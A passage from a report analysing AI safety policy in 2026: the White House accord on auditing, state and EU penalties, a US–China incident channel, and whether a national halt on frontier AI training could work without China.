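On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing. It covers Google and xAI, neither of which had publicly halted any training after the July attack. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. A committee of each company's board will review that company's compliance.

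NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles the early version of Responsible Care, with the important addition of an auditor. The auditor might discover that a company was ignoring a danger, but could not make the company stop.

Amodei describes the state laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency laws that require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These reports could spread alarm to other developers early, which Google's disclosure of its own incidents came too late to do. But California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and OpenAI, at $10 billion a quarter, earns that in about 13 minutes.

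The European Union's AI Act gives the strongest existing power of any measure in the table. If a general-purpose model poses a serious risk, the European Commission can tell its developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. If a new model raises revenue by 20%, as in the earlier example, a 3% fine costs about as much as an eight-week delay. But the Commission bases the fine on the previous year's revenue, so it deters a fast-growing company less. The Act also does not cover military AI, and an American or Chinese developer that stopped selling a model in Europe could keep training its successor at home.

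In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, Axios reported. Like the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl, the channel could make a danger common knowledge, but it doesn't require either country to halt anything. The talks might lead to a stronger agreement, though each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

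President Trump's opposition to an AI slowdown makes a federal law less likely to pass, and a regulator under him might not use its powers even if one passed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports him saying that whoever wins with AI wins. Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reports that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting disasters that he said would not happen. Garekar attributes his refusal largely to rivalry with China.

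Trump might change his mind after a worse accident. In 2019 he announced the grounding of the 737 MAX, though only after China and many other countries had grounded it. If China halted its AI development, Trump would lose his main reason for refusing, but few people expect China to go first.

### If only one country acts

A law that binds only American developers could let foreign ones overtake them, just as a scare benefits a company that ignores it. A law can also last longer than a scare, so the losses could accumulate. In the earlier example, if A, B and C lost 30% of their business three times in a row while D worked abroad, D's share of the market would rise from 10% to 24%.

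Even so, a national law would remove much of the commercial penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, and the customers Anthropic lost on OpenRouter in November seem to have gone largely to Google. If all three had to halt together, none would lose customers to the other two. The danger of falling behind another country would remain, and it matters most for military power.

A short halt might not erase the American lead. Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that halts would be too brief for China to catch up, that American export controls limited its supply of advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared their government. The last reason looks much weaker now that Chinese developers release strong models so often. The other two still hold to some extent. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay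 American developers by a few months. Tighter export controls might recover some of that time. Amodei supports three export control bills that Congress may include in a defense law before the end of 2026, and wants to limit China's remote use of foreign data centers.

A country can sometimes bind foreign companies through its own market. The Oil Pollution Act's double-hull rule covered foreign tankers that used American ports, which shipowners could not easily give up. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar rule for tankers worldwide. Similarly, a foreign AI developer might accept American safety rules to keep its American customers. But this leverage is weaker over open-weight models, which anyone can download, and over military AI, which a government may fund whether or not foreigners buy it.

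Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a few months would be enough. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small, and that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, far longer than the United States could stay ahead by itself. He wants the United States to halt AI research first, to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. If China refused and kept racing, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.
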